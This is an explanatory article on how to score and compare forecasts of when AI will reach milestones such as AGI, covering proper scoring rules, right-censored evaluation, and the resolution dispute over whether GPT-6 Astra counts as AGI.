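# Evaluating AI Timeline Forecasts When the Predicted Milestone Is Unprecedented

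## What a timeline forecast claims, and when it counts as right

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, including any probability that it never will. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Researchers, AI companies, policy institutes and hobbyists publish such forecasts, and they disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power, and a median of 2047 in a large survey of experts. It also found that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years.

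We can check a weather forecaster against thousands of days, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and few people think it already has, so the people who predict it have no comparable record. People therefore judge which timeline forecasts deserve trust indirectly, using scores that work before the event, checks on how forecasters revise their dates, tournaments, records on related questions, and a preference for simpler models. All of these methods require a forecast complete enough to score. Most eventually also require a rule for deciding whether the milestone has arrived, which is harder to supply.

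### The forecast as a curve

A complete forecast is a cumulative probability curve that gives, for every date *t*, the probability F(*t*) that the milestone arrives by *t*. The curve never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. If the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it never arrives.

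On the website Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities on future events and earn points for accuracy. In August 2025, its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a community forecast that combined the views of 1,674 people. The forecast gave a 25% probability of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030, with 2.3% left beyond the year 2200. The 50% date is the median, which means the forecasters as a group thought arrival by then about as likely as arrival later or never. The lower quartile is 15 months before the median and the upper quartile is more than three years after it, so the curve has a long tail to the right. Because the page has no separate entry for "never", someone who thinks such a system is impossible and someone who expects it in 2300 both put their probability beyond 2200.

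Many forecasters publish a 10–90% range instead of quartiles. The range runs from the date when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. This leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the range and a 10% chance that it arrives after the range or never.

Newspapers usually print only the median. Here are two invented forecasters who share one:

| Probability that the milestone arrives by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
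|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 62% |
| 2100 | 98% | 70% |
| ever | 99% | 75% |

Forecasters A and B would both tell a journalist "2040". A's 10–90% range is 2030 to 2060. B has no 90% date, because B's probability that the milestone has arrived never rises above 75%. B would give a government preparing for 2030 a risk three times as large as A's, and would give someone planning a pension for 2100 a much higher chance that the milestone will not have arrived by then.

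Some surveys ask for a date on the assumption that the milestone will arrive, and the median alone doesn't show that condition. Applying it to B's forecast means dividing every probability by 0.75. The conditional median therefore falls where the original curve passes 37.5%, around 2034 if the curve climbs evenly through the 2030s. That is six years earlier than B's original median, even though B's beliefs haven't changed.

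### Scoring a yes/no forecast

At any single date, the curve gives an ordinary yes/no forecast, such as the probability that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

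The squaring looks arbitrary but it is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. The score this forecaster expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast has the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a difference of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so a contest scored this way rewards exaggeration. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if something forecast at 0% happens.

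A second check, calibration, is possible when there are many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they gave a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and resolve 1,499 questions about current events, and about 29% resolved "yes". Answering 29% to every question would have given perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro model got a better score, 0.134, on the same questions because it gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't.

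One outcome is weak evidence for choosing between forecasters who differ by a moderate amount. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 70%. If the event happens, the 70% forecaster has the smaller squared error, 0.09 against 0.16, but this would be true even if 60% was the better number. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable one forecaster considered the outcome than the other did) favors the 70% forecaster by 7 to 6 if the event happens and the 60% forecaster by 4 to 3 if it doesn't, and neither ratio would persuade anyone who already had a view.

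Asking more questions helps to tell the two forecasters apart, but slowly. Suppose they disagree in the same way on a series of independent questions, and the events happen 70% of the time. After 10 questions, the 70% forecaster has the better total Brier score with a probability of only about 65%. After 100 questions the probability is about 84%, and it takes roughly 250 to get past 95%. Bosse and colleagues likewise complain that each forecasting question yields a single draw, so separating a good 70% from a bad 60% takes a great many questions. A timeline forecaster has only one milestone, and cutting the curve at 2030, 2031 and 2032 doesn't supply more draws, because one arrival date settles all the cut-offs.

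A single outcome is a real test of two forecasts when they are far apart. If one forecaster says 90% and the other says 10%, either outcome favors one of them by 9 to 1. But the test comes only at the cut-off date, and it doesn't test forecasters whose probabilities fall in between.

Waiting for an outcome is a bigger problem when the event is rare. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Forecasters who say roughly 0% build up a better record than those who say 2%, until the year it happens. If that is the fiftieth year, the 2% forecaster has accumulated a Brier score of 0.02 over the previous 49 years and the 0% forecaster has accumulated zero, where lower is better. The catastrophe adds 0.96 and 1.00 respectively, so the forecaster who had the right probability finishes only slightly ahead, with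 a total of 0.98 against 1.00. The log score would separate them decisively in the fiftieth year, but until then it also favors the forecaster who said 0%.

### What a first-time event takes away

An unprecedented event has no base rate, which is the frequency with which that kind of event has happened before. It also has no repeated trials, so a grader can't compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Forecasters still have plenty of evidence from the histories of other technologies, measured trends in the abilities that would make up the milestone, and nearer events that would probably come first. Each year that passes without the milestone is also an observation, which statisticians call right-censored.

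A forecaster who borrows a frequency from elsewhere has to decide which class of events to take it from. Any event belongs to many classes, and the classes have different frequencies. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn had already noticed in the nineteenth century. The choice can change a forecast substantially, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. The rule estimates the probability of an event from how often it has happened so far. After *n* years without the event, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that another *m* years will also pass without it. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, then by 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 22%. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance is 57%. The difference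 comes from a judgment about which years to count, not from any fact about AI.

Philosophers disagree about whether a forecast probability can be correct. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who wrote *Theory of Probability* (1974), held that objective probabilities do not exist. On his account, a probability is one person's degree of belief, shown by the bets that person would accept, and it only has to be coherent with the person's other probabilities. Someone who gives 60% to "AGI by 2040" and 50% to "no AGI by 2040" is incoherent because the two add up to more than 100%. Under a quadratic penalty, which adds the squared errors on both statements, this person scores 0.41 if AGI arrives by 2040 and 0.61 if it does not. Changing the probabilities to 55% and 45% lowers the penalties to 0.405 and 0.605, so the change helps in either case. But de Finetti would not fault a 5% forecast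 or a 95% forecast if each were coherent, because on his account a single forecast cannot be false.

Karl Popper thought that a single event could have an objective probability. In "The Propensity Interpretation of Probability" (1959), he took a probability to be a physical disposition of a set-up, such as a die and a way of throwing it, to produce certain frequencies when repeated. A set-up can have that disposition even if it runs only once. If the world of 2026 has a 70% propensity to produce AGI by 2040, then someone who says 40% is mistaken, even if nobody can ever find out. The weakness of this view is that it's unclear what to count as the set-up. The conditions behind a die throw are few and easy to copy, but those behind AGI include chip factories, research budgets, elections and wars. If we include all of them, nobody could repeat the set-up even in principle, and if we leave some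 out, the probability depends on which ones.

That looks a lot like the reference class problem again, and Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007) that it is. He goes through the main interpretations of probability and finds that each one either faces a version of the problem or avoids it by giving no guidance. De Finetti's view avoids it by allowing any coherent opinion, so it cannot explain why anyone should act on one opinion over another. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The probability of AGI by 2040 given the record since 1956 and the probability given the record since 2012 are then separate, well-defined quantities, and an unconditional probability need not exist. He concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which condition to use.

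People can grade forecasters without settling this dispute, because a Brier score needs only a probability and an outcome, and both exist on either philosopher's view. On either view, though, a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Whether or not AGI arrives by 2040, that outcome alone will not show whether "70% by 2040" was a good forecast.

### Who rules, and by what criteria

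People may disagree about whether a milestone has arrived. To score a forecast, someone has to rule on whether it has, using criteria written in advance. Forecasters call this ruling the resolution. Sempere reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely. The most frequently cited forecasting questions differ in what has to happen and in who decides whether it has happened.

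| Question | What has to be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One unified system passes four tests | Public demonstration or a credible statement by developers; a vote of three if contested |
| AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No named judge |
| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labor | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | No named judge |
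| XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Nick Bostrom |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 expert panel | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Agreement among most panelists |

The Metaculus question is the most concrete. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests. It must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score at least 90% on sentence puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten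 SAT exams. And it must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play. The system must also be integrated enough to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. If people dispute whether a candidate qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it.

The word "unified" in the question rules out combining passes from different models. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick pointed out that AI had reportedly met three of the four tests, with only the Atari game left. But those passes came from three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the count of three out of four overstates how close the question was to resolving.

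The original title also referred to "Artificial General Intelligence" without qualification. Metaculus later renamed the question "weakly general" and runs a harder one beside it. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the harder question involves expert-level answers in any subject, programming interviews and the assembly of a Lego set. In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, and June 2033 for the harder one. Much the same crowd, with the same news to read, gave dates more than five years apart because the criteria differed.

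Forecast dates also shift with the wording of the question, even when the substance hardly changes. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. One question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, which follows a list of particular occupations, asks about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation on the same terms. Alexander notes that the 2016 medians were 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2138 for full automation. For the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, Sarma and colleagues report medians of 2047 and 2116.

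An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the surveyed experts put it 69 years later. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought the matter through and made up an answer that suited the phrasing in front of them. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, offer the less plausible explanation that full automation also requires economic deployment. The survey's wording, "machines could be built", refers to feasibility. If Alexander is right, such a forecast partly reflects how the question was worded.

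Questions that rest on somebody's judgment have a different weakness, because the forecaster has to predict the judge as well as the technology. Forecasting when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm that AGI exists means predicting how demanding he is and whether he will be around and willing to say. The institute's later question uses a panel instead, so it doesn't depend on one person's temperament. But the panelists also supply the forecasts, and one who has predicted a late date has some reason to set the bar high. Still, unlike a fixed list of tests, a judge can apply the ordinary meaning of a word to a system nobody foresaw. The Metaculus question may stay open because of a test on a 1984 Atari game, even after most people have lost interest in whether AI can play it.

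The choice of criteria can reverse which of two forecasters scores better. Suppose that in 2020 an optimist put 70% on "AGI by the end of 2028" and a skeptic put 10%. In 2027 a company demonstrates one system that passes all four Metaculus tests, but accountants, nurses and electricians are still better than any machine at much of their work. On the Metaculus criteria the answer is "yes", so the optimist scores 0.09 and the skeptic 0.81. On the criterion of high-level machine intelligence the answer is "no", and the scores are 0.49 and 0.01. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so if the two never said which definition they meant, there is no fact about who won.

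Careful drafting reduces the problem but takes more work. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, ending with no outcome and no score. That matters little to a forecaster with hundreds of questions, but annulling a single milestone question could leave decades of forecasts unscored. As a compromise, Sempere prefers to ask several overlapping questions and combine them in an index, an approach he credits to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He admits that this takes more resources, that forecasters find near-duplicate questions dull, and that some concepts stay vague anyway.

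### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The lack of an agreed ruling on whether AGI has arrived became a practical problem in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to that model. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

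OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials to have met this definition. OpenAI's own figures, 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating multi-step workflows, leave room for doubt that it has.

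Most of the argument was about another test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. If a forecasting question's resolution criterion were "90% on ARC-AGI-3", with no software specified, its resolution would now be disputed. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, added that even a perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because the test's environments are closed and have fixed rules.

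Commentators disagreed about whether Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, said that Astra falls short of conventional definitions and that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The consultancy Forrester concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra qualifies under criteria it says it wrote in August 2025, and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. Those criteria were learning, collaboration and tool-building, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, and Forrester's analysts acknowledged that the learning they saw lasted only within a session and that the collaboration was unreliable. AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not establish AGI, and distinguished abilities that Astra lacks from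 abilities that nobody has tested.

Forrester's procedure deserves some credit because it fixed the criteria a year ahead, and a forecast can't be resolved without criteria set in advance. But Forrester wrote the criteria, applied them and announced the result, and no forecaster had agreed to be graded by them. The September evidence did little to resolve the questions that forecasters did answer, because the four Metaculus tests don't include ARC-AGI-3, the office-task benchmarks, or the mathematics and hacking scores that OpenAI advertised.

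The matter is still unsettled. By 19 November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, and in *AI #195* the newsletter writer Zvi was still unsure whether AI that could do all remote work would come within a year. Diario TI notes that Brockman himself had conceded that definitions differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined never came.

The question could still resolve much as his remark about looking back describes. Under the Metaculus rules, the milestone's date is the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges recognize it only later. If the three voters decided in 2028 that Astra had met the criteria all along, the answer would become September 2026, and everyone who had forecast a later date during those two years would have been predicting something that had already happened.

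## Scoring a predicted date before the event has happened

A timeline forecast covers every future date, but the Brier score grades one cut-off date at a time. Grading the whole forecast requires a different score that works before the milestone has been reached. Statisticians have long had the same problem with deaths in medical trials and failures of machine parts, and two of their scores can be used for AI milestones with little change.

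### Two scores for a date

The log score for a date is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the date the event happened. It uses a density, meaning probability per year, because the probability of any exact instant is zero. Suppose a forecaster spreads 20% evenly over the five years from 2030 to 2034. The density there is 0.04 per year, so an arrival in 2032 gives a score of −ln 0.04 = 3.22. A forecaster who spreads 40% evenly over the same five years has a density of 0.08 and a lower, better score of 2.53. Counting in months instead of years would add the same amount to both scores, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

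The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1[s ≥ t])² ds

Here *t* is the date on which the event happened, and 1[s ≥ t] is 0 for cut-off dates before *t* and 1 from then on. The result is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years between that date and the actual date. If a forecaster gives 50% to the start of 2030 and 50% to the start of 2040, the curve stays at 0.5 throughout the 2030s. If the event then happens at the start of 2032, the curve is off by 0.5 for the two years before it and the eight years after it, so the CRPS is 2 × 0.5² + 8 × 0.5² = 2.5 years.

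Both scores are proper, so an honest forecast has the best expected score. They differ in how they treat near misses. Suppose two forecasters gave the same density to 2032, but one put the rest of the probability on the years just after it and the other put the rest on the 2090s. If the event happens in 2032, their log scores are equal, but the first forecaster gets a better CRPS. Statisticians call the log score "local" because it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that it is essentially the only smooth, proper score for a continuous quantity with that property. The paper says that locality alone doesn't make a score better, but argues for local scores because of their mathematical properties and how they can be interpreted. There is a case for using the CRPS for dates, since if the event happens in 2032,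 a government that prepared for 2034 is better off than one that prepared for 2090.

The log score needs a probability density at every date, but most published timelines give only a few percentiles. The grader has to draw a curve through them, and the score depends partly on which curve the grader chooses. The CRPS is less sensitive to this choice because it uses the cumulative distribution.

### Closing the books at a fixed date

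Neither formula can be used without *t*. If the milestone has not happened by the evaluation date *τ*, the observation is right-censored, meaning the grader knows only that *t* is later than *τ*. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how to score forecasts with that knowledge. All three work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast covers seven days and the river usually stays below the flood mark throughout.

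The method alters the outcome and the forecast in the same way, then applies an ordinary proper score. If the outcome *t* is later than *τ*, the grader replaces it with *τ*. In the forecast, the grader keeps the curve up to *τ* and moves all the remaining probability onto *τ*.

With the CRPS, the altered forecast equals 1 from *τ* onward. The altered event has also happened by then, so the difference between them is zero and the integral stops at the evaluation date:

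censored CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1[s ≥ t])² ds, from 0 to *τ*

If the milestone has not arrived by *τ*, the score is the integral of F(*s*)². Any probability the forecaster placed before *τ* worsens the score, and probability placed earlier worsens it more.

With the log score, the altered forecast has a density *f* before *τ* and a single lump of probability at *τ*. The lump is 1 − F(*τ*), the probability that the event has not happened by then, which medical statisticians call the survival probability. The score is therefore

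−ln f(t) if the event has happened by *τ*, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it has not.

These scores reward honesty because a forecaster who believes the curve F also believes that the altered date follows the altered curve. The grader is therefore applying a proper score to an ordinary forecast of an ordinary quantity, so an honest curve up to *τ* has the best expected score. Taggart and colleagues present this as a special case of a more general theorem by de Punder and colleagues. The censored log score is older, and *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that it is proper.

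Both scores still work when a forecaster gives some probability to "never", unlike the ordinary CRPS. If a forecaster leaves 2% for "never", the curve stays at least 0.02 short of 1 after the event happens. That adds at least 0.0004 to the score every year, so the total is infinite. Stopping at *τ* keeps it finite. The log score includes "never" in the survival probability, along with all the dates after *τ*. A grader in 2030 therefore doesn't need to know whether a forecaster's remaining 60% was for the 2040s or for "never", and it doesn't matter that the Metaculus page described earlier has one entry for both.

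A grader needs to know whether the milestone has arrived. The Metaculus forecast of August 2025 gave "weakly general" AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026. If it had not arrived by that day, the forecast's log score was −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If a later ruling backdated the arrival to before that day, the grader would have to recalculate the score using the forecast's probability density at the revised arrival date.

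### Five forecasters and 10,000 failures

To test the censored scores, Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products from an assembly line and five forecasters who predict when each product will fail. The time to failure is the sum of three random waits, which average three months, two months and one month. Lucy knows only how failure times are distributed overall. Muli also knows how long each product's first wait is, and Hannah knows the first two. All three make the best possible forecast from what they know. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah but misjudge the last wait. Penny thinks it averages half a month, so she predicts failure too early, and Omar thinks it averages three months, so he predicts failure too late.

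Hannah's forecasts are the best by construction, and Muli's are better than Lucy's. Any sound score should agree, given enough cases.

| Forecaster | CRPS after every product has failed | CRPS at month 4, failed products only | Censored CRPS at month 6 | Censored CRPS at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
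| Penny | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

By month 4, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those gave Penny a better (lower) score than Hannah, 0.237 against 0.315. The score was the CRPS, which is proper when applied to every case, and the fault was in selecting only the early failures. Products that failed by month 4 usually had a short last wait, so Penny's mistaken belief in short waits fit them well. Under this procedure, any forecaster's best strategy is to pretend that failure by month 4 is certain and spread all the probability over those four months.

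Hannah again ranks first at months 6 and 12 under the censored scores, which include the products that were still working. The censored log score gives the same ranking, with 0.546 for Hannah and 0.711 for Penny at month 6. Taggart and colleagues do not report censored scores for month 4, but their proof holds for any evaluation date.

A fair comparison of AI forecasters has to include every milestone they addressed, with those not yet reached scored as still open. Graders can easily make the mistake of counting only the milestones that have been reached, which favors forecasters who give everything a high probability. Suppose ten milestones each had a 30% chance of arriving by 2026, and three did. One forecaster said 30% for each and another said 90% for each. On the three that arrived, the first has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second has 0.01, so the second looks much better, since lower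 scores are better. On all ten, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.57. A list made up only of famous failed predictions has the opposite bias, favoring anyone who always says "later".

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasting disasters. If people look at forecasts only after a catastrophe, then always predicting catastrophe is a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters aren't penalized for exaggerating in the meantime, because nobody evaluates the forecast until the event happens. The incentive to exaggerate seems at least as strong for AI timelines, since reaching a milestone makes news and another year without reaching it usually doesn't.

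### Formulas that reward the wrong forecast

Some scores include the open cases but are still flawed. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a "survival-CRPS" for medical predictions and said it was proper. The score equals the censored CRPS if the event has not happened by the evaluation date, and the full CRPS, including the part after that date, if it has.

Rindt and colleagues showed that forecasters can exploit the mismatch. Any doubt a forecaster expresses about the period after the evaluation date can only make the score worse, because it counts when the event comes early and is ignored when the event comes late. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by claiming that the event is certain to happen by the evaluation date, even if that is false. In one of their examples, a false forecast scored 1.646 and the true one 3.884, where lower is better.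 When Taggart and colleagues applied the survival-CRPS at month 2, it also ranked Penny ahead of Hannah, by 0.005 to 0.007. Stopping both versions of the integral at the evaluation date fixes the problem.

When the event has not yet happened, the scores in Hiroki Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) use weights based on how the probability is spread over later dates. The scores are proper if those weights come from the true distribution. But nobody has the true distribution, and an obvious substitute is the forecast being graded. The weights then change with the forecast, so a wrong forecast can get a better score through its effect on them.

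Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tested this on 1,000 simulated cases in which they knew the true distribution. In the set-up closest to a milestone forecast, all cases had the same fixed evaluation date, and about half of the events had happened by then. They compared the true forecast with four wrong ones. With weights taken from each forecast, Yanagisawa's version of the log score gave the true forecast 0.984 and a wrong one 0.980. His version of the ranked probability score, a relative of the CRPS, gave the same two forecasts 1.684 and 1.467. In a set-up designed to be exploited, three of the five scores tested ranked the true forecast last, behind four forecasts that placed almost all their probability at the far end of the time range. When the weights came from the true distribution, Yanagisawa's scores ranked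 the true forecast first in every set-up. The scores that Jonkers and colleagues derived also ranked it first in every set-up. At a fixed evaluation date, these are the same censored CRPS and log score that the Australian meteorologists use.

Some winning margins were very small, though. At the fixed date, the censored CRPS was 0.1129 for the truth and 0.1133 for the best wrong forecast. A proper score ranks the truth first on average over many cases, but the difference may be too small to notice with only a few cases.

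Another family of scores reweights the observed cases to make up for those that left the study early. These scores can be biased when forecasts allow for "never." *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) found that the standard reweighted Brier score can favor predictions that are too early when some cases never have the event. Suppose that 60% of cases are truly event-free at five years, half of all cases would still be under observation at that point, and 10% never reach either an event or an end of observation. By the paper's formula, a forecast of 50% event-free then scores best. The bias arises because the expected score leaves out the 10%, which would have favored a late forecast. Using a single evaluation date for all cases removes this problem if the grader counts every open case as having survived to that date, as the censored CRPS and log score do.

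### Medians can be scored and means cannot

Forecasters often publish only a median date. Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader can score a median fairly before all the events have happened. The grader replaces any date later than the evaluation date with the evaluation date, then takes the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the evaluation date is the start of 2035, and two forecasters give medians of 2030 and 2040. If the milestone arrives in 2032, the first is off by two years and the second by three, because 2040 counts as 2035. If it has not arrived by 2035, the first is off by five years and the second by zero.

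Other percentiles are scored the same way, but with unequal penalties for early and late dates. For a date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the milestone will arrive, each year too early adds nine times the penalty of each year too late. Ranges whose ends are percentiles can also be scored, including the 10–90% ranges in many AI timelines.

A mean date, also called an expected date, can't be scored before the event has happened. For example, two forecasts might both give an 80% chance of arrival at year 5, with one putting the remaining 20% on year 20 and the other putting it on year 25. Their means are 8 and 9 years. At year 10, both have made the same predictions about everything that could have been observed, so a score based on those observations cannot make 8 the best report for the first forecaster and 9 the best report for the second. The median doesn't have this problem, because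 it is year 5 for both. Any probability that the AI milestone never arrives also makes the mean infinite.

Even after every event has happened, a mean should be scored with a measure that suits it, such as squared error. Absolute error rewards reporting the median. When the meteorologists applied absolute error to the means in their simulation, Penny (0.706) beat Hannah (0.729), but Hannah came first under squared error. A grader should therefore find out whether a forecaster's "expected date" is a mean or a median before measuring how far off it was.

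A late percentile can be scored, but the score may reveal little about which forecaster is better. At month 6 of the simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90th-percentile forecasts both fell after the evaluation date for about 97% of the products, so their scores were nearly always equal. Ten thousand cases did not separate the two forecasters reliably, so the researchers had to run 500,000.

### What one score difference is worth

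A proper score's guarantee applies to averages over many forecasts, which weather offices have. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood-forecasting systems at eight places on an Australian river system, using forecasts issued at 665 times. More than 81% of the time, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. The censored CRPS for minor floods still differed between the systems, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.03).

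For AGI there is only one case. The log score is more useful here than the CRPS because a difference in log scores has a meaning even for a single case. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability or density that a forecaster gave to what happened. Subtracting A's score from B's therefore gives

(−ln p_B) − (−ln p_A) = ln (p_A / p_B),

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If B's score is worse than A's by 0.69, A made the observation twice as probable as B did. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) makes the same connection when it describes the log score as a predictive likelihood. A difference in CRPS can't be converted in this way.

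Two new forecasters, A and B, each think the chance of AGI arriving stays constant from year to year. A's median is 5 years from now, which implies a chance of about 13% per year. B's median is 25 years, which implies about 2.7% per year. The probability that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−t/5) for A and 2^(−t/25) for B.

Suppose two years pass without AGI. A gave this a 75.8% probability, so A's log score is 0.277. B gave it 94.6%, for a score of 0.055. The difference is 0.222, and e^0.222 is about 1.25, so the evidence favors B by 1.25 to 1. Someone who started with equal confidence in A and B should now give B a probability of 1.25/2.25, or about 56%, and A 44%.

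Suppose instead that AGI arrives exactly at year 5. Each forecaster's density is now the yearly rate multiplied by the survival probability, which is 0.1386 × 0.5 = 0.0693 for A and 0.0277 × 0.871 = 0.0241 for B. The ratio is about 2.9 to 1 in A's favor, so equal starting weights become 74% for A and 26% for B.

| What happens | A's log score | B's log score | Likelihood ratio | Weights on A and B after starting at 50% each |
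|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI after 2 years | 0.277 | 0.055 | 1.25 to 1 for B | 44% and 56% |
| No AGI after 10 years | 1.386 | 0.277 | 3.0 to 1 for B | 25% and 75% |
| AGI at year 5 | 2.669 | 3.724 | 2.9 to 1 for A | 74% and 26% |
| AGI at year 25 | 5.442 | 4.279 | 3.2 to 1 for B | 24% and 76% |

Each row covers the whole period from the start, so ratios from different rows should not be multiplied. Someone who moved to 56% for B after two years and then saw AGI arrive at year 5 should end at 74% for A, the same as someone who first updated at year 5.

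None of these ratios is large. Until the milestone arrives, the ratio in favor of B doubles about every six years and takes 27 years to reach 20 to 1. An arrival can favor A by at most 5 to 1, even if it comes tomorrow, because A's yearly rate is five times B's. An arrival after about fourteen and a half years favors B. People who began with strong opinions would mostly keep them. For example, someone who started at 90% for B would still be at 76% after an arrival at year 5.

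Like the log score, the CRPS is better for B after a two-year wait, at 0.002 years versus 0.042 for A. If AGI then arrives at year 5, B still has the better censored CRPS six months later, and A moves ahead only after about eleven months. This is because A accumulates penalties before the arrival for expecting AGI early, while B starts to accumulate large ones only afterward. The log score reflects the arrival immediately, so it is the better choice when the evaluation date might fall soon after the milestone.

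A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters and doesn't show that either is right. After two years without AGI, a third forecaster who had said it would never arrive would have a log score of zero, better than both A and B.

### After the evaluation date

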